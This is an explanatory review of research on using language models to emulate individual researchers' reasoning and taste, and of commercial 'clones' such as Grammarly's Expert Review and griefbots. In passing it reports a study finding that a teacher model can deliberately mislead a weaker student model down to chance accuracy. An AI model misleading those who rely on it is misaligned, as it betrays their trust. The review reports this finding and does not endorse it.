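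The study also tested whether accounting for changes in a justice's views helps. Averaging all earlier opinions equally improved accuracy by 11.7 points, giving recent opinions more weight improved it by 11.9, and using only the latest evidence for each trait improved it by 8.8. For these justices, a long record was more useful than the latest evidence alone. That may not hold for someone who changes their mind suddenly, because only their recent opinions would be relevant.

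### Well-known and little-known researchers

A model asked to answer as a famous researcher can probably recall the positions the researcher is known for. It is likely to be less reliable on the researcher's current doubts, or on their view of a new proposal that their closest colleagues disagree about. A fair test would use the researcher's private comments on papers published after the model was trained. Comments by colleagues with similar views would serve as a baseline, as the party line does in a study of politicians.

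A model given only the name of a little-known researcher, such as Hanne Brouwer, would portray little more than a typical researcher in her field, so her colleagues would need to give it her writing.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Behavior*, found that the kind of material also matters. They had models imitate social media influencers replying to followers, using retrieved facts, examples of style, and descriptions of how each influencer had reacted in similar situations. For one influencer, the average style score across four models rose from 46 out of 100 with a basic prompt to 59 with this material, and the reaction score rose from 71 to 78. The fact score stayed near 96, probably because short replies contain few facts to get wrong. The model that graded the replies also had to be given material about the influencers, because it had too little information about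 them to judge otherwise.

Brouwer's colleagues could check how much her name improves the model's portrayal of her by asking it the same questions about an invented researcher with the same job and field. If including Brouwer's name brings the answers no closer to her own, the model is basing them on her job and field.

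## Reproducing how researchers frame and solve problems

A researcher who changes subject may keep approaching problems the same way. If so, a model could learn that approach from their old papers and apply it to a problem they had not yet worked on. In March 2026, Gu and colleagues published a test of this using papers by 217 prominent AI researchers.

### The task

Gu and colleagues used only papers on which the researcher was first author, usually the person who did most of the work. They took the background, motivation, approach and solution from each introduction. PhD students did this by hand for 100 of the researchers, and the main results cover those 100. The team then grouped each person's papers by topic and kept the most recent topic for testing, so the test papers were typically about two years newer than the rest.

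The model reads the background of a test paper and has to write the approach and the solution. It does this in five conditions:

- with no other papers
- with two papers by a randomly chosen stranger
- with two of the researcher's own papers on earlier topics
- with two of the researcher's other papers on the same topic as the test paper
- with the test paper's real motivation, including its core idea

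Another model, GPT-5-nano, scores each answer from 1 to 5 on five kinds of consistency with the researcher. The table shows what each kind could mean for Hanne Brouwer.

| Score | What the judge looks for | Example for Brouwer |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational premise | The researcher's usual assumptions and way of posing problems | Assumes that a model can pass a test without having the ability it tests for |
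| Strategic preference | Their usual trade-offs between methods | Prefers a small experiment with a known answer to a large dataset |
| Logic mapping | Their usual route from a difficulty to a proposal | Starts from the simplest model that would evade a detector |
| Keyword style | Their characteristic terms | Writes "planted deception", not "backdoor" |
| Taboo avoidance | Whether the answer avoids methods they have criticised | Doesn't propose a bigger benchmark |

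An answer scores 3 if it is sound but any researcher in the field could have written it, and 5 if it fully reproduces the target researcher's habits.

### The researcher's earlier papers barely helped

These are the scores for foundational premise:

| Model | No papers | A stranger's papers | Own earlier papers | Own papers on the same topic | Real motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.02 | 3.55 | 3.77 |
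| Qwen3 8B | 3.51 | 3.28 | 3.51 | 4.07 | 4.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 3.81 | 3.54 | 3.78 | 4.10 | 4.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.16 | 4.08 | 4.26 | 4.51 | 4.64 |

Gu and colleagues conclude that models can imitate an individual's behaviour to a considerable extent, because models did better with the researcher's own papers than with another researcher's. But most of that difference comes from the irrelevant papers making answers worse than they were with no papers at all. Some of it also reflects the field rather than the person, because the other researcher could work in a different part of AI, such as computer vision when the test paper is about language.

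The better comparison is with models given no papers. Compared with that baseline, the researcher's earlier papers raised the average of all five scores by about 0.04 points for Llama and Qwen and 0.05 for GPT-5.1, but did not raise it for Gemini. Among the other models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.12 and Grok 4 lost 0.06. Taboo avoidance was the only score that rose for all four models in the table, which suggests that models pick up what a researcher rejects more easily than how the researcher thinks.

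Papers on the same topic helped much more, adding about half a point for the two small models and 0.2 for the two large ones. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't extract what stays constant in a person's thinking when the subject changes. A simpler explanation is that papers on the same topic show which methods people in that area use. Some may have come out after the test paper and built on it. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to give the model someone else's papers on the same topic. If those helped just as much, the gain would have little to do with the individual.

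A second benchmark also found little benefit from giving a model a researcher's past work. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5 the earlier studies that most influenced a future AI paper and asked it to write that paper's title and abstract. Adding previous papers by the future paper's authors raised the average score from 5.64 to 5.72 on a ten-point scale of similarity to the real abstract. The influential studies already reveal a lot about the authors' plans, which may have limited the gain. The average paper also had about five authors, so the gain might be larger for someone who works alone.

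### What the judge rewards

GPT-5.1 averaged 4.18 over the five scores when it was given no papers and not told who the researcher was. Llama averaged 3.71 even when it was given the real motivation. The scoring guide defines a 4 as an answer that captures the core of the researcher's way of thinking, which GPT-5.1 could hardly have done for someone it had no information about.

GPT-5.1 may have recognised some of the papers, since they were public and the background was copied from them. The judge probably also rewards good, detailed proposals regardless of whose they resemble. One of GPT-5.1's answers, about detecting opinions on Twitter, has eight numbered parts running from data collection to deployment, which gives the judge many places to find a match.

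The judge also receives the real solution and a profile that GPT-5-nano builds from the researcher's earlier papers and the test paper. An answer can therefore score well because it resembles the test paper, even if it doesn't reflect how the researcher usually works.

Vague answers are another problem for this kind of scoring. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models make five forecasts about the next few months of work in an area of machine learning, and a judge model compared the forecasts with later papers. When the models worked from a summary of recent research, at least one forecast came true 95% of the time for a small Qwen model and 76% of the time for the stronger GPT-4.1. The Qwen forecasts were broader, which may account for part of its lead.

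Human readers were much harsher than GPT-5-nano. Three PhD students read 100 answers that GPT-5.1 had written with the researcher's earlier papers. They judged that 9% had no relation to the researcher's thinking, 51% simply imitated the earlier work, 38% tried to transfer the researcher's way of thinking and failed, and 2% succeeded. GPT-5-nano gave answers written with these papers an average score of 4.22. With papers on the same topic, the share of successes rose only to 4%.

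The students agreed only moderately with one another, and they were judging how other people think. They also didn't rate any answers based on a stranger's papers, so we don't know how often they would have seen a success by chance. Still, the gap between their ratings and the judge's is too wide to take a score above 4 at face value.

In one of the printed examples, Qwen imitated an author's earlier work. The test paper is about whether language models can teach weaker models. Its real author treated explanations as a limited resource, so the teacher model predicts how the student would answer with and without help, and explains only where help would make the most difference. Qwen had two of the author's earlier papers, one about sentences joined by words such as "and" and "or", the other about grading students' short answers. It proposed building on the first paper's dataset and reusing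 that paper's training method and the second paper's text features, though these didn't fit the new problem.

### Techniques for getting closer

Gu and colleagues tried four ways to improve the two small models. The scores are again for foundational premise.

| Technique | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Own earlier papers only | 3.02 | 3.51 |
| Personality profile | 3.10 | 3.58 |
| Guided rewriting | 3.23 | 4.01 |
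| Fine-tuning on one researcher | 3.05 | 3.50 |
| Fine-tuning on all researchers, with a profile of each | 2.81 | 2.71 |

Guided rewriting did best. It starts with a draft based on the personality profile, searches the researcher's earlier papers for missing details and adds them. Then the model rewrites the draft to fit a description of the researcher's premises, strategy, logic, keywords and taboos. The judge scores these same five things, and the model is also told to replace general terms with the researcher's favourite ones, so some of the improvement must come from tailoring the draft to the scoring criteria.

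A separate score for how closely Qwen's answers matched the real solutions also rose, from 3.33 to 3.64, so the technique may have improved the proposals too. But several rounds of revision might improve any proposal. Running the same steps with someone else's profile would show how much the researcher's own profile contributed.

Fine-tuning one model on all 100 researchers' papers made its wording overlap more with the real text but its answers less consistent with the researcher being emulated. Gu and colleagues suggest that training on many people together averages away what is specific to each. Fine-tuning on one researcher's papers avoids that, but the researchers had only about 19 usable papers each, including those kept for testing.

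### What an introduction leaves out

Gu and colleagues acknowledge that discussion and revision shape an introduction, but regard it as a realistic approximation of how its author thinks. Whoever wrote the background already knew the solution, so the background leads up to it. In the paper on teaching, the background explains that good teachers work out what a student doesn't understand, and ends by noting that nobody yet knows how well language models can teach. Choosing that question was a large part of the author's contribution, but the model is given it. The benchmark therefore tests how researchers solve problems much more than how they frame them. The background also already contains much of the researcher's perspective, which may be why the earlier papers added so little.

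Besides collecting records of work in progress, developers can interview the researcher. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes a profile of one researcher that began with twelve statements of conviction and grew through interviews. The profile includes the reason for each view so that a model can apply it to questions the researcher has never considered, which should work better than extrapolating from the view alone. But researchers can't always explain how they work, and the account they give an interviewer may be as tidied up as the introduction to a paper.

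### Picking a scientist's next paper

*MirrorMind* (2025) presents a system that builds emulations of scientists from their publications. Each emulation has a searchable archive of the scientist's papers, summaries of how their interests changed over time, and a map of the concepts they use, with notes on their style of reasoning.

Its developers tested it on Sci-Twin, a benchmark covering 200 randomly chosen scientists from many fields, with 30 to 60 publications each. Half the questions ask whether a scientist has worked on a given concept. The other half show the scientist's recent papers and ask which of ten candidates the scientist wrote next. Another model had rewritten the candidates as summaries so that the scientist's writing style couldn't reveal the answer.

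Guessing would pick the right paper 10% of the time. GPT-4o mini picked it 42% of the time without any memory of the scientist, 52% with MirrorMind, and 48% with the best competing memory system. A small Qwen model picked it 37% of the time without memory, 49% with MirrorMind, and 47% with the best competing system. Most of the success therefore came from the recent papers in the question, and most of the rest came from having an archive of any kind. The part of MirrorMind designed to capture how a scientist thinks could have added at most a few percentage points.

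Although the developers call them "style-based", these questions mainly test whether someone continues with the same subject. That probably explains why a person's record helped here but hardly at all in Gu and colleagues' benchmark, where the subject always changed.

A harder test used 20 researchers and 151 questions. The model read the abstract of one paper and had to choose the keywords of the researcher's next paper. The wrong options came from the same journal or conference, or from works the paper cited. MirrorMind raised GPT-4o mini's score from 52% to 55%, or four more correct answers. The share of questions with the right answer among its top three choices rose more, from 62% to 74%. When the options come from the same field, knowing the researcher helps the model narrow them down but does little to help it pick the right one.

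The system also uses emulations to find ideas that a scientist would miss. An emulation of the scientist rates how obvious each idea would seem to them, a general model rates how feasible it is, and the system recommends ideas that are feasible but not obvious. In a blind comparison involving emulations of 15 scholars, researchers preferred these ideas to a general model's 60% of the time. If each scholar judged one pair, that is nine wins out of fifteen, which random choices would match or beat 30% of the time.

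### Impersonating physicists and philosophers

*Can Machines Philosophize?* examines researchers' beliefs about their field, which neither benchmark measures. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera had GPT-3.5 impersonate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science. In an earlier survey, these researchers had rated their agreement with 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100.

The prompts contained none of these people's writing. A physicist's prompt gave their field, their years of experience, and whether their work was theoretical or experimental, and basic or applied. A philosopher's prompt gave the position they had chosen in the debate about whether science describes the world as it really is.

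On average, the simulated answers came within 8.4 points of the real ones for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. But real answers to the same statement varied much more from person to person. They were often spread across the whole scale or piled up at one end, while the simulated answers clustered around a central value. The simulated people were also more consistent in their philosophy than the real ones. The survey studies show the same drift towards the average. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano came no closer to the physicists' averages than GPT-3.5 did.

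Pizzochero and Dellaferrera aimed to compare populations, and they acknowledge that the similarity between a person and their simulation can be limited. The method might be useful to a sociologist who wants to know roughly what physicists think of a statement, but it can't show what a particular physicist thinks. Even a good prediction of someone's views on electrons would reveal little about how they would design an experiment.

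### From a proposal to a result

All three studies stop before any research takes place. Gu and colleagues prompt the model for a solution with "concrete results", but it can't run an experiment, so it has to invent results or predict them. GPT-5.1 predicted that its Twitter system would outperform simpler ones. The real papers often report findings in this part of the introduction. The paper on teaching, for example, reports that a teacher model can lower its student's accuracy to chance by deliberately misleading the student. Knowing how the author thinks would not be enough to predict that figure.

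A researcher's judgment also shows in how they react to results. Suppose Brouwer's new detector catches every planted deception on the first try. She might suspect that it is reacting to a quirk in how the examples were made, and spend a week checking. An emulation that had learned from the introductions to her papers might report a success, because introductions seldom mention such checks.

MirrorMind had emulations of relevant scientists propose how to tackle each of 50 difficult questions from several sciences, and combined the proposals into a plan for each question. A separate model answered six of the questions correctly with these plans and three without them. MirrorMind did not test plans from a general model, so the improvement may have nothing to do with emulating those particular scientists.

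Gu and colleagues did not ask the researchers in their benchmark whether they would accept the models' proposals, and similarity to the published paper is a poor substitute for that judgment. GPT-5.1's plan for a new system had little in common with the real Twitter paper, which described a competition and its dataset, but the author might still have thought the plan worth trying. A proposal that closely matches the published paper could also contain a mistake that would lead the author to reject it.

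## Predicting which research ideas a researcher prefers

A researcher may want to pursue a proposal that they would never have written. Several teams have therefore had models predict which of two proposals a researcher would choose. These choices reveal part of the researcher's taste, or their judgment of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing.

### What a choice reveals, and how predictable it is

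A researcher choosing between two proposals doesn't write any prose, so a model can't score well by copying their style. General habits such as harsh marking don't affect the choice either, because they lower both proposals' scores equally. Hanne Brouwer's choice therefore depends on how good most people would think the proposals are and on her own stable views about particular proposals, called the person-by-item signal.

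No model can predict every choice, because researchers are inconsistent. Suppose Brouwer judges the same pairs twice, without remembering her earlier answers, and repeats a share a of her choices. Let q be how often she makes the choice she usually makes. If q is the same for every pair:

a = q² + (1 − q)², so q = [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2

If a researcher repeats 80% of her choices when shown the same pairs of ideas again, a model that knew her usual choice on every pair would be right 89% of the time. This maximum accuracy is lower if some pairs are harder for her than others.

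The same formula works for disagreement between people. If two randomly chosen researchers agree on 68% of pairs, a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match a typical researcher at most 80% of the time. It would need information about the individual to do better.

The 68% comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark on Anthropic's alignment science blog. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers assigned to each proposal. At first, their preferences agreed 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. After that, agreement between researchers who had not discussed a proposal with each other rose to 68% when one of them reported strong confidence. Across all confidence levels it was 49%, so discussion did not bring the group as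 a whole closer together.

Only some of these disagreements reflect taste. In the recorded discussions, 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Another 17% arose because someone had misread the proposal, and there is no reason to reproduce those errors in an emulation. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal (90 minutes for 15). A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this kind of exercise gave people enough resources to form a considered opinion.

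### Learning one researcher's preferences from 15 choices

In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with what researchers have in common and then correct for the individual. A language model scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity, which here means how convincingly the proposal claims to save computing resources. These scores are the same for every researcher.

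Next, the method learns how much weight each criterion should usually get. Fan and colleagues rewrote published papers as proposals, removing the results, and had three language models choose between proposals in pairs. These models could see what happened later, including citations and follow-up work. The "population" whose preferences the method learns therefore consists of language models with hindsight and includes no researchers.

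Finally, the method adjusts the weights to fit one researcher's choices:

U = (w + Δw) · x + rules

Here x is proposal A's six scores minus proposal B's, w is the population's weights, and Δw is the personal correction. If U is positive, the method predicts that the researcher will choose A. For example, suppose A is one point more novel and B is one point more parsimonious. With population weights of 0.8 for novelty and 0.3 for parsimony, U is 0.5 and the method predicts A. If Brouwer's choices lower the novelty weight to 0.5 and raise the parsimony weight to 0.7, U is −0.2 and the method predicts B.

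The personal rules cover preferences that depend on context, such as liking novelty only when a proposal has a certain feature. The method keeps a personal rule only if it applies to at least five of the 15 choices, corrects at least one wrong prediction and doesn't make any correct prediction wrong.

Seven researchers who work on quantum algorithms each judged 25 pairs of proposals in one sitting. The method learned from 15 of these choices and predicted the other 10. A prediction counted only if the method chose the same proposal when the order was reversed. Choices the researcher was more confident about counted for more.

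| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, given the 15 choices | 0.479 |
| GPT-5.5, given a profile based on them | 0.481 |
| Best of the other prompted methods | 0.524 |
| Best earlier method that trains a model on preferences | 0.642 |
| Population model alone | 0.680 |
| Population model with personal weights | 0.679 |
| Population model with personal weights and rules | 0.693 |

The lead over the prompted models comes partly from the scoring. The formula gives the same answer in both orders, so it would score about 0.5 by guessing, while a language model that guessed separately for each order would score only 0.25. Models often change their answers with the order. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals shifted models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

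Most of the method's success came from the population model. Learning about the individual added 0.013 to the score, or about one more correct prediction among the 70 test choices if all count equally, which could easily be luck. When Fan and colleagues used a smaller language model, the population model scored 0.538 and learning from the 15 choices raised this to 0.613, so personal information may help more when the starting point is weak. But the score had been higher after 13 choices, at 0.648, which shows how unstable results from such small tests are.

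The researchers had different tastes. Two of them, shown the same ten pairs, made opposite choices on five. A model that predicts the same choice for everyone must be wrong about one of the two researchers on each of those five pairs, so the population model got five of their ten choices right. The personalised version got eight. On the five pairs where the two researchers agreed, both versions got six of the ten choices right. Across all ten pairs, personalising raised the number of correct predictions for one researcher from four to eight and lowered it for the other from seven to six. Fan and colleagues chose this case as an illustration. Since the gain across all seven researchers was so small, predictions for the other five probably got slightly worse.

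A trial with 20 researchers in several fields tested whether the method was useful in practice. The researchers browsed proposals selected by either the personalised method or GPT-5.5, which had the same record of their past behaviour. When the two selected different proposals and the researcher engaged more with one, it was the personalised method's choice 68% of the time. The trial did not test the population model alone, so the advantage may have come from better general judgment rather than personalisation.

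### Generating ideas for a particular researcher

With more data, a model can learn individual preferences without a fixed list of criteria. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 ideas, five for each of 400 research requests. They trained a separate 27-billion-parameter model on each person's ratings and tested whether it could predict which of two ideas that person rated higher. They also trained models on ratings by three language models, which they treated as researchers.

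| Whose ratings trained the model | Accuracy for researcher 1 | Accuracy for researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| Researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The models trained on the two researchers' ratings were almost interchangeable. Training on a researcher's own ratings instead of the other's improved accuracy by two points for one researcher and five for the other. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the team used the test ratings to choose which version of each model to keep. The models trained on language models' ratings did much worse, though they also received different input. A predictor can therefore learn a good deal about preferences that two human researchers share and a language model lacks, but little about how the two researchers differ.

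TIGER then uses each predictor to train a small model that writes ideas. The model gets a higher reward when the researcher is predicted to like its idea. Before the idea reaches the predictor, another model rewrites it in plain language so that persuasive wording doesn't raise the reward. A third model lowers the reward if the idea has faults such as misrepresenting earlier work.

In blind comparisons with ideas from GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025, one of the two researchers preferred TIGER's ideas in 19 of 30 cases and the other in 17 of 30. If both had chosen at random, they would have picked TIGER's ideas in at least 36 of the 60 comparisons about 8% of the time. Personalisation would be better tested by checking whether a researcher prefers the generator trained for them to one trained for someone else. Gu and colleagues ran that test only with the three language models, and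 each model's choices favoured the generator trained for it.

### Simulated researchers and real ones

Such studies are much cheaper when language models replace real researchers, and Fan and colleagues also added 100 simulated researchers to their seven real ones. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is risky. It describes a research assistant that infers a profile from papers a researcher selects, then suggests ways to tailor its answer to a question. In tests with simulated users, a language-model judge that saw the profile preferred personalised suggestions to generic ones more than 90% of the time. In an early trial, five real people liked both kinds about equally.

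Balepur and colleagues then interviewed 21 researchers while they used the assistant. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of its output, but their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the automatic measures had missed. Some profiles attributed a feature of one paper to all of a researcher's work, and others stated the opposite of the researcher's position. When four language models predicted which outputs the researchers had liked, none did better than always giving the more common answer. The study concerns literature reports more than choices between projects, but an emulation of Brouwer built from her papers could easily make the same errors, and only she could reliably identify them.

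### The taste of a community

Other work treats taste as something a whole field shares. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and they use citations to measure the community's judgment. They trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers matched by field and date. Their 30-billion-parameter model picked the more cited paper 82.7% of the time, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4, which did not have this training. But citations combine the decisions of many people, including some who cite a paper only to criticise it, and they don't show what any one researcher would choose to work on.

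The *TASTE* benchmark uses researchers' own preferences. It contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and the others were close to chance. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Stronger models have come out since.

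Models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the researchers had been told to disregard. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy. Examples of researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations often relied on crude shortcuts, such as which techniques a researcher seemed to like.

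The benchmark is meant to measure expert judgment in general, but one researcher supplied about 40% of its preferred answers. A model could therefore raise its score by learning that person's taste.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025, had them write research proposals, and compared these with papers that the research communities published in 2026. One measure was overlap in the works cited. Another was whether a proposal shared a paper's type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach or research plan, with rarer matches counting for more.

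Human papers don't match one another closely either, so Zhong and colleagues used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. The models averaged about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. They matched problems and motivations much more often than approaches and plans. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because people writing in mid-2026 could read papers from earlier that year. Each set of 300 proposals also had fewer chances of a match than the thousands of human papers in the larger fields, but writing many more proposals did not close the gap. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, so the strongest ones may do better.

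A low score could mean that the models had good ideas that nobody had pursued. To check, 11 reviewers assessed proposals and papers without knowing which were which. On average, they rated the proposals' chances of success at 50 out of 100 and the papers' at 71. Proposals that matched no human paper got the lowest ratings. But matching human ideas doesn't guarantee quality, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most and received the worst reviews.

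Even a perfect emulation of Brouwer would do badly on IdeaTaste, because she pursues only a few of her field's many directions. By contrast, a model that always knew her field's majority view could predict most of her choices and still be wrong about every proposal on which she disagrees with her colleagues. Those disagreements are the main reason to ask Brouwer in particular.

### From predicting choices to emulating a researcher

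A predictor like Fan and colleagues' can sort a long list of proposals for Brouwer to read, but it can't explain her choice, raise an objection or suggest a change. It can predict that she would prefer A to B even when she would reject both. It may also be right for the wrong reason. Brouwer likes that the right answer in the planted deception proposal is known in advance, but none of the six criteria covers this. The method might still predict her choice because the proposal scores well on depth, then fail on the next proposal with a known answer. A personal rule could capture her reason only if it applied to a third of the pairs she had judged.

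The predictor is also less reliable when another model uses it to produce ideas. It learned from ideas that a researcher had rated, but the generator searches for ideas that score highly, including those the predictor overrates. When Gu and colleagues removed TIGER's checks for general quality and kept the taste reward, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose ratings had trained the predictor, preferred the full version's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. When they removed the taste reward and kept the checks, it preferred the full version's ideas in 51. The quality checks therefore contributed more than the taste reward to GPT-5.6 Terra's preference for the full version.

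## Clones of the living and the dead in use

Researchers who predict which proposal a scientist will prefer can check the prediction by asking her. Most people who use an emulation outside a study can't do this, because the person being emulated is too busy to answer, has left the company or has died.

Companies often sell emulations of specific people as clones. Experts and celebrities license clones that answer their followers, work teams keep clones of colleagues who have left, and bereaved people talk to griefbots, emulations of the dead. The builders use the same prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning methods as researchers. The products differ less in these methods than in who chose the source material, who can correct mistakes, and whether the person agreed to be emulated.

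### Playing back what a person said

John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, recorded 30 hours of thoughts and answers about Henry David Thoreau's memoir *Walden* for the company Rebind. Readers discuss the book with a chatbot that inserts his commentary word for word and credits it to him, as he explained in Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026). Rebind has a contract with each of its commentators.

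This design makes it hard for the chatbot to attribute to Kaag something he never said. The software can still choose badly, for example by answering a widower's question about loneliness with Kaag's remark about the pleasures of solitude. But the remark would be his, and a reader could see that it didn't fit. The drawback is that the chatbot has nothing from Kaag on subjects he never discussed.

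A griefbot made from recorded interviews can play back a grandmother's own stories. If someone asks what she thinks of a great-grandchild born after her death, the griefbot must either give no answer or use a language model to invent one.

### One file for capability and one for manner

When an engineer leaves a company, her standards for reviewing code may survive only in old comments, chat threads and notes on system failures. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes free software that turns such traces into a "skill", a folder of written instructions that an AI agent can load when it needs them. Anthropic's Claude Code and several other agents accept this format.

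Suppose Hanne Brouwer moves to another institute, and her old group wants to keep some of her judgment. Someone enters a name and a few facts about her, then imports her e-mail, chat logs, documents and review comments. A language model goes through this material with two sets of instructions. It uses one to extract how she works, including her procedures, technical standards, review criteria and rules of thumb, and saves the results in a text file called work.md. It uses the other to extract how she expresses herself and deals with people, and saves those results in persona.md.

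The software then combines the two files into one skill. It also makes a separate skill from each, so that the group can use her review criteria without her manner. The files might contain entries like these:

| File | Possible entry for Brouwer |
|---|---|
| work.md | Before trusting a detector, sketch the simplest deceptive model that would evade it. |
| work.md | Prefer experiments in which the right answer is known in advance. |
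| persona.md | Writes short sentences and jokes at her own expense. |
| persona.md, correction | Scene: a student shows a surprisingly good result. Wrong: "Great work!" Correct: "What would make this go away?" |

Users correct the skill in ordinary language, such as "she would not say that". If the correction is about her work, the software rewrites the relevant section of work.md or adds a new one. If it is about her manner, the software stores the scene, the wrong response and the right one, as in the last row. It saves the previous version each time so users can undo a bad correction.

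Written files are easier to check and correct than a fine-tuned model. Brouwer could read work.md in a few minutes and strike out a rule she doesn't follow, but nobody can find her views by reading a model's weights. Keeping work.md as a separate file would also make it easier to test how well the model emulates her judgment, apart from her prose.

A file of rules can be useful without being faithful to a specific person. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a code reviewer's skill that checks authentication, input validation, rate limits, response formats and exposure of sensitive data before smaller problems. That list might help a new employee, but many careful engineers would have written much the same one.

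The corrections have a different weakness: after Brouwer leaves, they come from colleagues and record what those colleagues think she would say. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can introduce an editor's bias and make disputed material look settled. Suppose the skill approves of the plan to plant deceptive behaviour in models, as the real Brouwer would. A colleague who remembers her only as an opponent of benchmarks might change the skill to disapprove, replacing her view with the group's mistaken picture of her.

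### What nobody tested

Zhou and colleagues describe how the software works and how widely people share its output, but they do not claim that a skill reproduces a person or improves anyone's work. They also leave open whether a skill finds the same faults as the expert, whether corrections cause new errors, and whether a skill for a public figure invents motives.

On 28 May 2026 the project had about 18,500 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and star projects to bookmark or endorse them. Its public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors. Zhou and colleagues, who report these counts, treat them as evidence that the skills are in circulation but warn against reading them as a sign of quality.

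For a proper evaluation, they suggest building the full skill, the work-only skill and the manner-only skill from the same material and comparing all three. That would show what each file contributes, but not whether the contribution is specific to the departed engineer. Testing that also requires a skill built from another engineer's traces. If both engineers' skills find the faults the departed engineer usually caught equally often, the first has captured what engineers in general look for rather than what this one did.

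The same software can make skills for public figures and for people in the user's private life. For a public figure, it adds a research stage that favours the person's own writing, long interviews and documented decisions over short summaries. A program then checks whether the skill includes links to its sources and a statement of its limits. This check can catch a missing link, but as Zhou and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish that the content is true.

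### Advice under the names of experts

In August 2025 the writing service Grammarly launched Expert Review, which offered paying subscribers comments on their drafts under the names of well-known people, including the novelist Stephen King, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the investigative journalist Julia Angwin. Angwin described the tool in *Class Action Complaint* (2026), her suit against Grammarly's owner, Superhuman.

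After a subscriber submitted a draft, the tool displayed a message that it was finding experts, then another that it was "Applying ideas from" the ones selected. Short comments appeared beside particular passages, each with an expert's name. Clicking a comment opened a longer suggestion, labeled as "inspired" by the expert, and the subscriber could insert an example into the draft.

Superhuman seems not to have asked any of these people for permission. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* reproduces a disclaimer stating that the names did not indicate affiliation or endorsement. The list also included professors who had recently died.

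The journalist Casey Newton discovered in March 2026 that he was one of the experts. He reported in Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* that the tool gave bad advice under the name of the technology journalist Kara Swisher. Superhuman first offered experts an opt-out, then disabled the tool on 11 March. Angwin sued the same day. Shishir Mehrotra, Superhuman's chief executive, apologised and said the company was redesigning the tool, which had been used very little. He also said the legal claims had no merit and the company would fight them.

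Angwin said in *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) that the edits under her name "were making the sentences worse, more complex". She can judge better than anyone whether she would give a piece of advice, but she was suing the company, and nobody scored a random sample of the tool's comments.

Almost any editor might make the comments quoted in her complaint, "Sharpen the opening" and "Lead with personal stake." One could test whether the tool's advice is specific to each editor by running the same draft through its versions of Angwin and King, removing the names, and asking people who had worked with them to say whose comments were whose. If they did no better than chance, the names would be adding authority to the advice without changing it much.

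Newton's article also raises the question of how different this is from what other AI companies do, since people can ask an ordinary chatbot to edit as Swisher would. Mehrotra said that the tool drew on public information from other companies' language models, so its advice may have been little better than that of the portrayals built from a name alone. The difference is in what the user is likely to believe. Someone who types Swisher's name into a chatbot has asked for an imitation, whereas an Expert Review subscriber submitted a draft, and the tool chose the expert, supplied her credentials and put her name on the comment.

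Kaag similarly said that Grammarly was using scholars' names to make its feedback "feel more credible", and he called the defence that the suggestions were merely inspired by their work "garbage". He has a commercial interest, as Rebind sells a rival way of doing this. But his clone lets readers check what he said, because the words it attributes to him are his.

### A dead man's video in court

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. At the sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-generated likeness of him addressed the court. The likeness introduced itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI" (Michigan Public, 2025), then forgave Horcasitas and said that in another life they could probably have been friends.

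Wales wrote the script for the Pelkey video herself, as she told Gault (2026) in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, and AI supplied the face and voice. The video wasn't an emulation in the sense used for the other systems here, because no language model worked out what Pelkey would say, but it shows how people respond when invented words come from a familiar face.

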